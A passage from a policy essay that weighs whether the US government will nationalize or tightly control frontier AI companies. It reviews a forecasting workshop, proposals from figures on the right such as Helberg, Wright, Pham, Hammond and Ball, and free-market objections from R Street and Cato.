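They list thirteen kinds of lever, most with options ranging from mild to severe. Oversight could range from regular reports to officials stationed permanently inside a company, like the resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. The government could ask companies to disclose large training runs, require permission for them or ban them above a certain size. It could require security clearances for key researchers, restrict their travel or, at the extreme, conscript them. It could also buy a minority stake in a company, demand a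 "golden share" with a veto over major decisions or buy the whole company. Other levers cover management appointments, joint research, customers, permitted uses, computing power, secrecy, cybersecurity, containment of dangerous models, and taxes and profits.

Full consolidation is unlikely on this account because it would have major drawbacks and add little. Several leading developers are parts of companies worth more than a trillion dollars, and the government couldn't easily separate their AI work from those companies' other products. Shareholders would fight a takeover in court and in Congress. Officials would also worry that removing competition would slow American companies while China caught up. They would gain little from ownership if they could already decide who uses a dangerous model and how.

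*The Atlantic* reached a similar view in 2026 after talking to about a dozen former officials, policy experts and legal scholars. According to Claw Times, the magazine concluded that a full seizure, with top researchers working in secure Pentagon rooms, was "in all likelihood not going to happen".

The Trump administration's interventions in companies have weakened one part of this case, the claim that American politicians' belief in free markets would hold them back, which seemed reasonable in 2024. There have been so many interventions that the Council on Foreign Relations treats them as a single, evolving pattern of state behavior. They make public stakes in AI companies easier to imagine, though absorbing trillion-dollar companies is no easier than before.

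A different problem is that the thesis is very hard to refute. If ordinary contracts and reporting rules count as soft nationalization, then the government has also softly nationalized airlines, banks and drug makers, and the prediction is only that the government will regulate AI as it regulates other industries. To make a stronger claim, supporters need to specify which measures they expect and roughly when.

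### The forecasting workshop

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, made the most careful attempt to put numbers on the government's future role in frontier AI. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025) describes a three-hour online workshop with 11 participants. Six were professional forecasters, and the other five were experts on US AI policy whose combined experience included the Pentagon, the CIA, a national laboratory and the public sector divisions of two AI companies.

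The organizers avoided the term AGI because they wanted a threshold that was measurable in principle. They chose AI that makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving algorithms and model designs than they would be without modern AI, and called it AIR-10. They counted a project as government-led only if the government decides when development starts and stops, acquires the finished model, and is free to use it as it sees fit. A project would not qualify if the president could halt a company's training run but never did, or if a law entitled the government to a copy of the model afterwards.

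The participants had to suppose that AIR-10 first appears in the United States by the end of 2035. On average they gave a 34% probability that a government-led project would build it. The experts' average was 40% and the forecasters' was 28%. They divided the total among five scenarios:

| Scenario | What the government does | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | Coordinates two or more laboratories in one project | 14% |
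| Private contractor | Signs a voluntary contract with a single company | 9% |
| Government laboratory | Builds the system in its own laboratory from start to finish | 4% |
| Nationalization | Takes over a company's project partway through | 4% |
| Legal compulsion | Forces a company to build the system | 3% |

The two scenarios that rely mainly on cooperation make up about two thirds of the total. Participants thought the government would want to draw on talent from several companies without favoring one, and one participant noted that a consortium might need coordination more than congressional funding. They saw little political support for nationalization or compulsion, but five thought compulsion would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI. They gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project if there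 was one.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney also showed participants 35 earlier American technologies. Government-led projects accounted for 78% of the very expensive megaprojects but only 23% of the notable AI models. Weighting all five groups of technologies equally implied a 59% chance for AIR-10. Eight participants raised their estimates slightly after seeing this.

The remaining 66% includes outcomes in which the government still intervenes. Three participants thought it more likely that the government would acquire an AI system after a company had finished it, which would be a large intervention but fails the strict test. Several said that officials may care more about a later stage, closer to superintelligence. If the government launched a project a year after AIR-10, Aschenbrenner could claim to have been right, even though the workshop's question would already have resolved against him.

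The workshop's eleven participants can't settle this question, and they didn't claim to. Their 90% ranges for the main question averaged 11% to 61%. The forecasting site Metaculus, asking a slightly different question, put the chance of a government project at 13%. Cheng and Katzke, whose 2024 paper set out the soft nationalization thesis, deliberately gave no probabilities. Still, the workshop is enough to show that Aschenbrenner was overconfident. He treated an outcome as nearly certain by 2028 when informed people gave it about a one-in-three chance by 2035. They gave the consortium, the scenario closest to his own version, a 14% chance.

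The economist Sebastien Laye overstated the result in the other direction. In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), he said the exercise confirmed that a new Manhattan Project wasn't feasible. A 34% forecast doesn't confirm that, especially when a consortium was the most likely form. Laye preferred to copy the pandemic vaccine program, with the government setting goals and tests, coordinating computing power and helping with security.

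Anderson-Samways and Delaney also point out that confident predictions of an American project carry a risk. If other governments believe the project is inevitable, they may start their own first, which would give Washington the rival it needs to justify one.

### How to tell who is right

Aschenbrenner's looser predictions, such as that the national security state will get "very heavily involved", have more or less come true. In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). But everyone in this debate expected heavy involvement, so this doesn't help decide between their positions. The stricter versions of their predictions differ. The soft nationalization thesis came without a deadline, so the table applies Aschenbrenner's deadline to both to let readers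 compare them.

| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's national project | By the end of 2028, at least two leading companies train their best models in one program, federal officials decide when training starts and stops, and the core researchers work at a secure site | At the start of 2029 the leading companies still train their best models separately and make these decisions themselves, although AI has advanced about as fast as he expected |
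| A government-led project, as the workshop defined it | When AIR-10 first appears, an agency has controlled its development and has its own copy to use freely | A company controlled its development, even if the government bought or took a copy later |
| Soft nationalization | By the end of 2028, national security concerns have produced several binding controls, such as permission for large training runs, clearances for researchers or directors chosen by the government, and the companies remain separate | Controls are still mostly voluntary, or the government has merged the companies into one program |

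AI progress hasn't stalled, so the next two years should be a fair test of Aschenbrenner's political reasoning. If it had stalled, the lack of a government project would be little evidence about that reasoning, because the advances he expected to trigger one would not have happened.

In December 2026 the leading companies are still separate and competing hard. The safety accord that their executives signed with Trump in September commits them to internal controls, outside auditors and new board committees. Trump described this as self-policing, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, likewise reads the accord as a decision to stay with self-regulation. Its text allows that Congress may later turn these steps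 into law, which would count toward soft nationalization. The government has been much rougher with individual companies. In February, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to lift its limits on military use, as *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* recounts. This coercion pushed a leading AI company out of government work, whereas Aschenbrenner expected the government to pull such companies in.

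The law may not prevent even the strongest version of a government takeover. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a president could use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept contracts and to control the supply of computing power. If the government's project took most of the available chips, nobody else could train a frontier model, which would amount to a ban without a vote in Congress. Such a chip allocation order would be a clear early sign that Aschenbrenner was right.

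Government ownership alone would be weak evidence for this argument, because it could happen for unrelated reasons. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, August 2026) proposes that the government take over the two companies if investors abandon them, and run their models for the public good. Trump and some populists want public stakes in AI companies for reasons that have little to do with spies or superweapons. Under either policy, the government could own part of a frontier AI company that still chose its own training runs and sold to the public.

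## Support on the right for a national effort against China

Conservatives who want a national AI effort talk mostly about China and much less about who should own the technology. They argue that the first country to master AI will gain power over the others, that the United States tends to notice a rival's progress late, and that it has recovered before by mobilizing industry.

### The case for mobilizing

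Jacob Helberg was then a member of the commission that recommended the AGI program. On the day the recommendation came out, he argued that countries that are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power (Martina and Tong, 2024, *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*).

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With U.S. Secretary of Energy Chris Wright* (2025), Wright, Trump's energy secretary, asks his audience to imagine the world if Germany had built the atomic bomb first. He says that if China got meaningfully ahead in AI, the United States would become "the secondary nation of the planet". Roosevelt couldn't have known that Germany would never get close to building a bomb, and Kuiken's case for a national project as insurance depends on the same kind of uncertainty.

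The longest version of the case is Benson Pham's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, in Hamiltonian Journal. Pham is a student who founded the San Diego State University chapter of the Alexander Hamilton Society, a foreign-policy group. He expects AGI to run many research projects in parallel, speed up engineering and support military and intelligence work, all much faster than human teams could. If he is right, a lead in AI would produce leads in other fields, which is a better reason to care about coming first than the history of any single weapon.

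Pham thinks the United States has been unprepared in this way before. In 1940 it lacked the industry to fight Germany and Japan at once. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In the 1980s Japan took over much of the semiconductor market, and a Pentagon advisory board warned in 1987 that American weapons depended on foreign chips. He sees the same thing happening now, with Chinese models only months behind American ones and China planning to invest a trillion yuan, about $138 billion, over twenty years through a new state fund.

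These precedents support a fast response to a visible setback. The Soviet satellite was in orbit and the Japanese chips were on sale, so the rival's achievement was clear in both cases. Kuiken went further and asked for a response before there was any proof of a setback.

Pham describes three earlier cases in which government and industry worked together. Roosevelt's War Production Board, run by a Sears executive, directed the production of about $185 billion in arms and supplies. After Sputnik, the government created the research agency now called DARPA, which has no laboratories of its own and pays companies and universities to work on problems that its managers choose. It helped to produce the internet, GPS and stealth aircraft. In 1987 fourteen chipmakers formed SEMATECH, a research consortium that split its $200 million annual budget with the Pentagon, and by the early 1990s the American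 chip industry led the world again.

Pham gives SEMATECH most of the credit for that recovery. A trade agreement with Japan, South Korean competition in memory chips and demand for American microprocessors also helped, so it's hard to say how much the consortium mattered. The wartime example is stronger, but it involved more force than he suggests. He points out that Roosevelt didn't nationalize Detroit's factories, but Roosevelt's officials ordered carmakers to stop making civilian cars in February 1942, and the government paid for and owned many of the new war plants.

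He is more convincing about why companies can't do everything themselves today. In some places, a new data center may wait up to seven years for a grid connection, and only governments can approve transmission lines or license reactors, however much private money is available.

Some people who take China just as seriously reject this approach. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and his co-authors warned that a Manhattan Project for AGI could provoke hostile countermeasures, Fortune (2025) reported.

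### Jacob Helberg

Helberg, who recommended a national AGI program, now runs part of American economic policy toward China. He worked at Google from 2016 to 2020 and joined the commission in 2023 as an appointee of Kevin McCarthy, the Republican speaker of the House. From 2023 to 2025 he also advised Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI-based software to the military. He co-founded the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings technology executives together with members of Congress, and campaigned for the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business.

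*AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile but detailed profile by the Revolving Door Project, which monitors federal appointees, lists his donations and investments. He gave $1 million to a pro-Trump political committee in the 2024 campaign and more than $800,000 to another. When he entered government he promised to sell his Palantir shares, but kept his interests in two venture capital firms that have invested in many AI companies, including OpenAI. He therefore has a financial reason to prefer a national effort that works through such companies, though his argument about first movers may still be right.

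His actual request in 2024 was modest. He gave Martina and Tong faster permits for data centers as an example of how the government and companies might work together. Companies would welcome faster permits with or without a race, and the permits would give the government no claim on their models.

In October 2025 the Senate confirmed him as under secretary of state for economic affairs. That December he launched Pax Silica, an agreement among friendly countries to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other things that AI depends on. By July 2026, 22 other countries and the European Union had signed it. The United States has pledged $250 million to an associated investment fund intended to direct $4 trillion, mostly from other sources, into energy, minerals and chips.

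Helberg explained the principle behind this at a January 2026 event (Hudson Institute, *Pax Silica*, 2026). He called the private sector America's "biggest weapon" and said the government is worse at building things in-house. His example was NASA, which had served its purpose but now leaves most satellite launches to SpaceX and other companies. He didn't want the government to run Pax Silica's projects, because he thought only private companies would run them efficiently enough to win. He was talking about mines, factories and logistics rather than AGI, but the reasoning would apply at least as well to AI companies, which are further ahead of the government than mining companies are.

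Helberg accepts strong government control over who uses the resulting models. In early June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing unspecified national security grounds. Anthropic complied, and the government restored access three weeks later. Helberg defended the ban in an interview with Seth (2026), *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*, as a way to protect US and allied critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. On this view, a company can own its model, decide how to train it and keep the profits, but still need the government's permission to sell it abroad.

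### The draft order of July 2024

Trump's allies used the name "Manhattan Projects" four months before the commission did. The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024) describes a draft executive order that would have started a series of such projects in military technology. The draft also called for an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations" and for new "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and protect AI systems from foreign adversaries.

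Employees of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank led by former Trump officials, had helped with the draft. The institute said the draft wasn't an official position, and Trump's campaign said that only Trump and his authorized staff could announce policy. The draft is therefore good evidence of what some people around Trump wanted, but only weak evidence that he had agreed to it.

As The Washington Post describes it, the plan was for weapons rather than AGI. It also called for "Manhattan Projects" in the plural, and having several would give up one of the original project's main advantages, a single overriding goal. The newspaper expected the military spending to benefit companies that already had Pentagon contracts, such as Palantir, the weapons maker Anduril and the data company Scale, and noted that important executives at these companies supported Trump.

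Helberg also worked on AI policy for Trump that year. The Revolving Door Project says he and his associates drafted an order to undo President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, but doesn't say whether it was the same document. Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office. Revoking it required only his signature, whereas a series of military projects would have needed money from Congress.

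### Wright's second Manhattan Project

Wright has used the comparison more often than anyone else in the administration. It comes naturally to him because his department descends from the Atomic Energy Commission and runs the laboratories at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. Laskey reports in *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’* that Wright used the phrase "the next Manhattan Project" for AI outside Robert Oppenheimer's old house in Los Alamos, three weeks after taking office.

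Later that week, on February 28, 2025, Wright went further at Oak Ridge. "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project," he said, as quoted in the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025). He was opening a much smaller effort, a one-day event where more than 1,000 scientists at nine national laboratories tried out commercial AI models on research problems and gave feedback to the companies that had built and still owned them. OpenAI was a co-host, and Anthropic also took part, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*.

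Wright's larger plans were about electricity. WPLN reported that at Oak Ridge he also promised to promote nuclear power there, mainly to supply AI. In his September talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, he said the United States already had the companies, technology, scientists and private capital, so only a failure to build enough generating capacity could stop it from leading.

He said utilities planned to close 100 gigawatts of capacity over the next five years, mostly coal and gas plants, and to build 22 gigawatts. His figures left out wind and solar power, which depend on the weather. The country would lose 78 gigawatts, when he thought it needed to gain at least 100 to stay ahead of China. To close this gap of 178 gigawatts, he was using emergency powers to keep coal plants open and speeding up permits for new plants.

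The most forceful measure Wright described requires power companies to keep open plants they had planned to shut. He described no comparable demand on AI companies. If he is right that AI companies lack only electricity, the country doesn't need a government program to build AGI, and his "Manhattan Project 2" is an energy policy justified by an AI race. The Genesis Mission, the AI-for-science program he now runs, goes further.

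### Two other models from history

Some supporters of a national effort think the atomic bomb project is the wrong model. Pham prefers industrial partnerships and proposes a National AGI Consortium. Congress would charter it, but private members would hold a majority on its board. The consortium would coordinate permits, grid connections and access to the national laboratories' computers. It would also fund research that no single company has enough reason to pay for, such as methods for testing models and for understanding how they work internally.

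The government would release its money as the consortium reached agreed milestones, and the member companies would match it. Pham gives no total, but a consortium that helped to build data centers and power lines would presumably need far more than SEMATECH, which cost the government about $870 million over its life and its members almost as much. Pham would forbid the "National AGI Consortium" to develop AGI products of its own. Its members would continue to build and own their own models.

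Pham responds to objections from others on the right. Libertarians say that officials don't know enough to pick winners, and he replies that officials would only clear obstacles and guarantee demand. Some conservatives accept the goal but expect waste. He concedes to them that the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor factories, got slower and more expensive as politicians added unrelated conditions. He proposes a better design, with independent audits and a requirement that Congress renew the consortium every five years or let it end.

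He finds a third objection the hardest, that companies will capture the program to enrich themselves. He answers it with competitive contracts, audits and Pentagon oversight. But he undermines this answer when he explains how the consortium would survive politically. It would spread benefits among states with data centers, districts with defense contractors, and research universities, whose representatives would vote to renew it. This is how critics expect a program to outlive its usefulness. If its beneficiaries can use each five-year vote to defend the consortium, the vote isn't a real chance to close it.

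Sebastien Laye bases his proposal on Operation Warp Speed, the first Trump administration's program to develop Covid-19 vaccines. In his Washington Examiner essay, he proposes that the government set goals, help with security, fund a few ambitious research projects in public laboratories and startups, form partnerships with allies and manage how the results become public. He doesn't say who would own the models or what the program would cost. He probably expects AI companies to keep their models, since he rejects direct government management and the vaccine companies kept their products.

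Laye was certain that such a program could produce AI that makes AI research ten times faster within a year. He offered little support for this beyond the speed of the vaccines. Warp Speed's advance orders let vaccine makers build factories without risking their own money. Frontier AI companies already have paying customers and investors willing to take large risks, so a government guarantee would change their behavior less. Laye's case for help with security is better, since he is right that Silicon Valley has little experience with foreign spies.

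### Hammond's project for AI safety

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, proposed the most intrusive of these programs in May 2023, for the sake of safety. His blog post for the foundation calls for a joint venture that the leading AI companies would have to join. The Department of Energy or another civilian agency would oversee it.

His plan sorted AI research by risk, much as biologists sort laboratories. Companies could freely continue low-risk work, including almost all their existing products. For medium-risk work, such as training a model somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, they would have to disclose their plans confidentially, accept outside audits and keep the model's weights private. They could do the riskiest training only in government-owned data centers, some of them top secret, with no connection to outside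 networks.

Hammond also wanted the government to pay for models far more powerful than any company could then justify building. Researchers could test their limits and look for deception or attempts to gain power, years before such models became cheap enough to sell. He put the cost at several billion dollars, at a time when the highest estimate for training GPT-4 was $200 million. The government would also train models for its own work, partly as a "hedge against runaway corporate power".

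He admitted that the project might accidentally create a superintelligence, but he would rather find out under controlled conditions than in a company's ordinary data center. That preference is reasonable if the controls work, but a government that had secretly trained the world's most powerful models would be tempted to use them for more than tests. To outsiders, the project would look much like a race to build AGI.

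Hammond has since rejected that kind of race. In Center for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path*, recorded while Congress was debating the tax bill that passed in July 2025, he reminds his hosts that his proposal was about safety. He says building AI at a secret federal site with a five-gigawatt data center would be very dangerous and also "in some ways decelerationist", because companies left to themselves would move much faster than the Defense Department. He prefers international standards, easier permits for power and data centers, and controls on chip exports. He would combine stricter safety rules for frontier AI companies with broad deregulation of other industries.

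His goals have changed little since 2023, when a few billion dollars would have put the government far ahead of every company. But by 2025 the largest technology companies were spending hundreds of billions a year, so a government that wanted to see dangerous abilities early would mostly have to look at the companies' own models.

### What supporters want the government to do

These six positions are the main detailed ones from supporters of a national effort on the right, and they can be compared on the questions that matter for nationalization. They are too few to represent the right as a whole.

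| Position | Owner of the models | Source of money | Main role of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft order, 2024 | Not stated | Government, amount not stated | Military projects and fewer regulations |
| Helberg | Companies, by implication | Mostly private investors | Permits, supply chains and limits on foreign access |
| Wright | Companies | Private investors | Electricity and permits |
| Pham | Companies | Government and companies, in matching amounts | Infrastructure, shared research and guaranteed demand |
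| Laye | Not stated, probably companies | Government for some research, total not stated | Goals, tests, coordination and security |
| Hammond, 2023 | Government for the models it trains for its own use, otherwise not stated | Government, several billion dollars | Compulsory joint venture and secure data centers |

None of the six asks the government to own a frontier AI company. Hammond's 2023 plan comes closest, with public data centers and some public models, but he has since argued against a federal program to build AGI. Four of the six want public money for research or military projects. Helberg, Wright and Pham want more electricity or quicker permits, and Hammond now does too. None proposes a DX rating for AI, although Helberg voted for the commission's report, which proposed one.

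Helberg and Pham both contrast American companies with China's state-led system. They prefer to rely on private firms because they regard them as America's main advantage, which a government takeover would give up. They might still support more government control, given their sense of urgency, if companies failed to protect their models or declined to work for the military. Hammond's 2023 plan would have settled such disputes by forcing companies to comply. The others don't say what should happen if a company accepts the government's help and then refuses what the government asks for in return.

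## Opposition on the right to government ownership and control

Most supporters of a national AI effort want companies to keep their models. Critics on the right doubt that the government would allow this once it held shares or controlled access to computing power. Free-market conservatives oppose government ownership on grounds that would apply equally to steel or airlines and do not depend on AI improving. A smaller group opposes it largely because they expect AGI soon.

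### Thierer's case for markets

In early June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take a half stake in the largest AI companies, and Trump spoke warmly of public stakes. Within days, Adam Thierer responded to both in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, the free-market think tank where he works. He calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalization, and calls equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships "soft" nationalization. He rejects both because he thinks they share the premise that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets.

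His economic argument is that markets are a discovery process. Nobody knows in advance which designs, products or companies will work. Competing firms find out by trying different things, most of which customers and investors abandon. If the government co-owns the industry, officials have to decide which firms and technical approaches to support before anyone knows which will work. Someone choosing a national AI champion in early 2015 couldn't have picked OpenAI, which didn't exist yet.

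*Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, by Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute, compares AI today to the internet in 1996. It cites later headlines that declared Yahoo the winner in search and asked whether MySpace would ever lose its monopoly. The comparison is a strong argument against a single state-run project, which would have to bet on a few approaches. It is weaker against a plan to take equal stakes in all the leading companies, since the government could then stay neutral among them, though it would still have a reason to protect them from newcomers.

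Thierer also expects political favoritism, and his main example is the airlines. The economist Alfred Kahn wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to equate the public interest with the interests of the existing companies. President Jimmy Carter later appointed him to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and prices. Kahn decided that the airlines had captured the board so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help passengers, and he worked with Congress to abolish it. Thierer sees the same pattern in American broadcasting and telephones, where licenses and controls on prices and entry protected monopolies for decades.

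All of these companies were private, so their history shows that an industry can capture its regulator without government ownership. That makes it better evidence against a powerful AI regulator than against public stakes. Thierer is wary of both, but other conservatives want a regulator as a way to avoid government ownership.

R Street looked at actual part-ownership in a follow-up on "golden shares", stakes that give a government special influence over a company. It covers three European companies, and only one of them supports the argument cleanly:

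- **Deutsche Telekom.** The German government kept a large stake after privatizing the company in 1996. The company lobbied for rules that protected its old copper network, and Germany fell behind Scandinavia in broadband. But the Norwegian state owns more than half of Telenor, Norway's main telephone company, and the Swedish state is the largest shareholder in Telia. State ownership can't be the whole explanation.
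- **Airbus.** France and Germany fought over which country's workers would lose their jobs after the A380 airliner ran more than two years late. R Street admits that Airbus also broke Boeing's dominance, which is roughly what supporters of a national AI effort would call success.
- **Renault.** In 2015 the French government wanted to stop Renault's shareholders from opting out of a law that gave long-term owners, including the state, double votes. It spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake from 15% to almost 20%, and won.

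The Renault case is the most relevant to AI. The government could control the company with a fifth of the shares because it had written the voting law. An ordinary investor with a fifth of an AI company could not gain control this way.

Finally, Thierer argues that officials could use part-ownership of an AI company to influence what its models say. He notes that the Trump administration has used its special share in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. He adds that Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, has threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war and over comedians' remarks about Trump. Carr did not need shares in the broadcasters to make these threats, but part-ownership of AI companies would give officials one more way to pressure an industry whose products answer people's questions.

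R Street instead suggests broad-based taxes to share the wealth from AI and rules that apply to everyone to deal with its harms. A law against fraud, for example, covers fraud committed with a chatbot. Such general laws help less when a single model can find and exploit weaknesses in critical systems, because they mostly punish people after the damage is done. Thierer mentions Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that raised this problem, only as an event that set off another round of extreme proposals, so readers who think such models are a serious danger will want more than he offers.

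### Cato and state corporatism

Scott Lincicome, who directs Cato's trade policy center, wrote about government shareholding more broadly before the argument over AI stakes began. *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism* (Lincicome, 2026) defines state corporatism by the lasting and usually financial interest the government gains in how one company does. A tariff or a tax credit helps a whole industry and needs no further government involvement, whereas a government that owns shares has a reason to care about the company's share price from week to week.

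He accepts that the federal government has owned companies before, but says it did so in emergencies and planned to give up its ownership. During the financial crisis it put $50 billion into General Motors, took 60.8% of the company, sold the shares over the next few years and lost $10.5 billion. The government took its recent stakes without an emergency and has set no end date for them. By February 2026 it held shares in 12 companies. Huddleston and DeHaven count more than 20 by June.

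Lincicome's best example of coercion is Intel. Congress had subsidized new chip factories, and Intel was counting on $8.9 billion in grants. Trump publicly demanded that the company's chief executive resign and threatened to hold back the money. After a meeting at the White House, he dropped the attacks and the government got 9.9% of Intel in return for the grants. The government paid $20.47 a share when the market price was $24.80, a discount worth about $1.9 billion at the other shareholders' expense. It can also buy another 5% cheaply if Intel stops manufacturing chips for others, which discourages Intel from leaving that business even if leaving would make financial sense.

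Intel's shares had roughly doubled by the time Lincicome wrote. A supporter of public stakes would call this a good investment, but he sees it as a sign that investors are chasing political favor and taking money away from better companies. He may be right, but he also counts the loss on General Motors against the government, so it's hard to see what financial result would change his mind. His legal and political objections don't depend on share prices and are more convincing.

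One of those objections is that each intervention sets a precedent for the next. Lincicome's predecessor at Cato warned Congress in 2011 that if people judged the car bailouts a success, a smaller crisis would be enough to justify the next intervention. DeHaven has since argued that Trump's stakes in companies made it easier for Sanders to propose public ownership. Sanders did not need Trump's example to favor public ownership, but Republicans who defended the Intel deal now find it harder to object to his bill on principle.

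With AI companies in particular, Cato's analysts worry most about the government having several roles at once. A regulator may hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower the value of the government's shares, and a procurement office may prefer a company that the government partly owns. The analysts don't think a "voluntary" stake would be truly voluntary, since the same government decides on the company's contracts, power supply and antitrust cases. They also ask whether part-ownership would give agencies access to user data that they couldn't otherwise get.

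Cato would apply existing law first, avoid a patchwork of state rules and limit the government's own use of AI. In July, *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* (Huddleston and DeHaven 2026) went further and asked Congress to forbid federal stakes in AI companies and clarify the limits of powers the executive branch already has, including procurement, export controls and informal pressure. Those powers may matter more than government ownership. The June limits on foreign access to Anthropic's models led the company to suspend the models for all users, even though the government had no stake in Anthropic.

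### Sacks on "Central Government AI"

David Sacks, who chaired the president's council of science advisers and had been Trump's AI adviser, posted a warning on June 5, 2026, that drew on both free-market and populist fears.

He had some sympathy for the Sanders plan, but he didn't suggest that the government would do anything good with the shares. According to Gizmodo, he wrote that he could see the plan's appeal, "including with many on the right". He blamed Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had talked for years about AI's enormous risks without explaining its benefits and had only recently begun to take back their predictions of mass job losses. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as writing, "I could almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax." He sympathized with the public's anger and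 seemed to enjoy the idea of making the executives pay.

He argued that conservatives who fear a central bank digital currency, which could let officials watch or block payments, should worry even more about a "Central Government AI". Social media companies restricted some posts during the Covid-19 pandemic, but an AI system under political control could go further by rewriting history, watching Americans on a large scale, and making benefits depend on approved behavior. It would "curate reality", in his words. This censorship would also be harder to notice than a deleted post, because users never see the answer a chatbot might otherwise have given.

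Curating reality doesn't require AGI, since a chatbot that most people trusted would be enough. It doesn't require government ownership either, since private companies ran the social networks in Sacks's example. Sacks partly recognizes this when he says that nationalization would accelerate a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. But a private company could curate reality too, and the only protection he implies against that is that people could use a competitor.

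Trump, his former boss, was not persuaded, and told reporters later the same day that he was discussing ways for Americans to become partners in the AI companies.

### Ball's case for people who expect AGI

Dean Ball has developed a case against nationalization for readers who take AGI seriously, across four jobs. When he criticized the commission's proposal in November 2024, he was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University. In 2025 he worked in the White House science office and was the main staff author of the administration's AI Action Plan. By March 2026 he was a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, and in June he announced that he was joining OpenAI. His opposition to nationalization now suits his employer, though he held the view before joining. He also opposes giving the government shares, although OpenAI has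 proposed it.

His 2024 argument in Hyperdimensional began with the military uses the commission had listed, such as autonomous drones and better target recognition. He doubted that large general-purpose models would underlie most of them. Like the critics of Aschenbrenner who compare AGI to electricity, he thought AGI would help an army mainly by running the factories, supply lines and communications behind the weapons. He suspected that the bomb was the wrong analogy for AGI.

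Ball also asked what the government would add. It could pay for enormous data centers, but he wasn't sure that AGI needed them. Each further improvement in a model's predictions requires exponentially more computing, and he expected the next generation of large models to disappoint. This argument has held up poorly, since by June 2026 Ball was treating $100 billion data centers as a fact of the industry (quoted in Willison 2026). His doubt that the government is needed holds up better, because private investors are paying for these data centers without a Manhattan Project. But he now adds that they will do so only if the companies can sell their best models around the world.

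Ball takes the dangers of AI more seriously than the comparison with electricity might suggest. In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2026), he said that people can use AI models to launch cyberattacks without an arsenal or an intelligence agency. He still called nuclear weapons a poor analogy for AI but accepted that the government has some role in preventing catastrophic misuse.

Ball is much firmer about ownership. He thinks state ownership of superintelligence would almost certainly end in tyranny, according to TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026), a summary of a March interview. A government that owns nuclear weapons has power mainly over other countries, but superintelligence would be a tool that ordinary people use every day, and Ball expects them to depend on AI to learn and express themselves.

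### What Ball would let the government do

Ball wants the government to oversee AI companies roughly as it oversees banks. A bank examiner checks whether a bank manages its risks properly but doesn't approve each loan. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), which Ball co-wrote before joining the White House, likewise argues for rules that cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. This fits his expectations about AGI, because he thinks the most important decisions will increasingly be about how a company uses a new model internally, perhaps to build the next one. In his view, a rule that applies only when a model goes on sale would come too late.

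He would also give a large part of the work to private auditors, and he welcomes recent state laws that require AI companies to publish safety information. Cato's analysts are warier of state rules. The executive branch has been considering a self-regulatory body, like the finance industry's, that every frontier AI company would have to join. According to Lawfare, the body's rules would have the force of law, with appeals to a supervising agency and then to the courts.

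Kahn's warning that a body supervising a few very large companies may come to protect them applies to all of this. Banks had examiners before 2008, and the government still ended up supporting more than 700 institutions. Ball would presumably answer that the alternative is worse, because if there are no rules when a dangerous model arrives, officials will improvise them in a hurry. He thinks this happened after Mythos.

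For emergencies, Ball would use the Defense Production Act's power to put government orders first. If SpaceX refused to build a rocket the military needed, he says, the government shouldn't seize the company, but it could take the next place in the queue for a launch and pay for it. The AI Action Plan applies a similar idea to computing power by having the Pentagon make arrangements with cloud companies in advance. Ball said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he had described this in such mundane language that few people noticed it meant the military could commandeer the country's data centers in a national crisis.

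Ball's support for giving the government priority in emergencies looks inconsistent with his 2024 complaint that a top priority rating for AI would come close to a command economy. The commission, however, wanted the rating for an open-ended race, while Ball wants priority only in emergencies. But the president decides what counts as an emergency. Ball said that a government with "effectively infinite needs" could legally crowd out every other customer, although it would have to find the money to pay market rates.

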